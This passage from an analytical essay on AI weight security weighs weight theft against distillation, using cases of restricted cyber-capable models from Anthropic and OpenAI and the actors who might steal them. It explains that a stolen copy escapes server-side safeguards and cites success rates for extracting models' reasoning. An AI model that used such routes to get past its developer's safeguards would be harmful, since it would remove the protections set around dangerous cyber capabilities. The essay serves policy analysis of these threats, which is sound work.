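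The difference is large by Anthropic's own figures. On ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, Mythos 5 captured 10.75 "capability flags", compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Someone who stole Fable's weights would not be limited to Opus's answers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted. Filters that run on a company's servers don't apply to a stolen copy, so a thief who took Fable 5's weights would get Mythos 5 as well.

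Some organisations do get the restricted outputs. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with companies such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase for defensive work. The government suspended the newer models in June, then let some "trusted partners" have Mythos 5 before Fable returned to general sale, according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). An insider at one of these partners, or a hacker who broke into one, could collect Mythos's answers, but a few known partners are much easier to watch than millions of customers.

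OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. When it began releasing the model in September 2026, it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported. The version on general sale refused advanced cyber requests. If both versions use the same weights, as Anthropic's do, a thief would get the abilities that customers cannot buy. A distiller could still buy Astra's output on ordinary programming tasks.

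OpenAI warns that a student model trained on many harmless answers about coding and defence could learn skills that also apply to attacks, as Kaunismaa and colleagues found in chemistry. Anthropic has said that some of Mythos Preview's cyber ability emerged from general improvements and not from deliberate training. If that is typical, followers will gain some of the same ability as their own models improve, even if they never see a Mythos answer. Withholding a function therefore delays followers, but probably not permanently.

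A distiller can get even less from a model that the developer uses only internally. There is no related product to query and no partner to compromise, so the options are to steal the weights, steal the methods used to build the model, or develop an equivalent.

### Who the secrecy stops

Weight security can still matter even when a model's outputs leak. Its value depends on how much sooner a thief would get the capability than he could by other means. Suppose a state could match a new model in 12 months without copying, and distillation reduces this to seven. Keeping the weights secret then protects a lead of seven months instead of 12, about two fifths less, but seven months may still be worth a great deal. If the developer keeps the model internal for nine months, the distiller would need 13 months, so distillation saves the state no time and secrecy protects the full 12.

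A small group, such as a criminal gang or a start-up, has little reason to steal weights if it only wants to match older frontier models. It can download an open-weight model and add a particular skill by distillation or a modest reinforcement-learning run. Few small groups could steal a current frontier model by breaking into a leading AI company, and none could afford the reinforcement learning needed to bring a partial copy up to the level of the original. A public leak would give them the weights without a break-in, and they could run the model for tens of thousands of dollars a month. For small groups, the main effect of weight security is to prevent them from getting a frontier model through such a leak.

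A company with its own chips and researchers gains most from distilling a rival's outputs. It can sell the model it trains, whereas selling access to stolen weights would invite prosecution and sanctions. Toner calls distillation a breach of the terms of service, while Ding became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Better security around a rival's weights makes little difference to a company that wants to match the previous generation of models at a lower price. It would matter more to a company trying to equal the current leader, although that company could hide a theft by using the stolen model only to train its own.

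A well-funded state has the most to gain from stealing weights. It can use distilled or open-weight models for routine work, and CNAS reports that China's military and security services have already adopted models from DeepSeek and others. But a model that is seven months behind and lacks the most dangerous skills won't meet the needs of an intelligence service that wants the best available hacking model. The service can afford the chips to run a stolen model, and it doesn't need to sell the model or admit to having it. RAND judged in 2024 that states are also the attackers companies find hardest to stop.

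Better protection of outputs could give a state that had relied on extracting a model's reasoning more reason to steal the weights. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54 per cent of the time against the original GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, though those results may not hold up against real attackers. Toner warned Congress that focusing too narrowly on distillation could draw attention and resources away from other threats, including break-ins and insiders.
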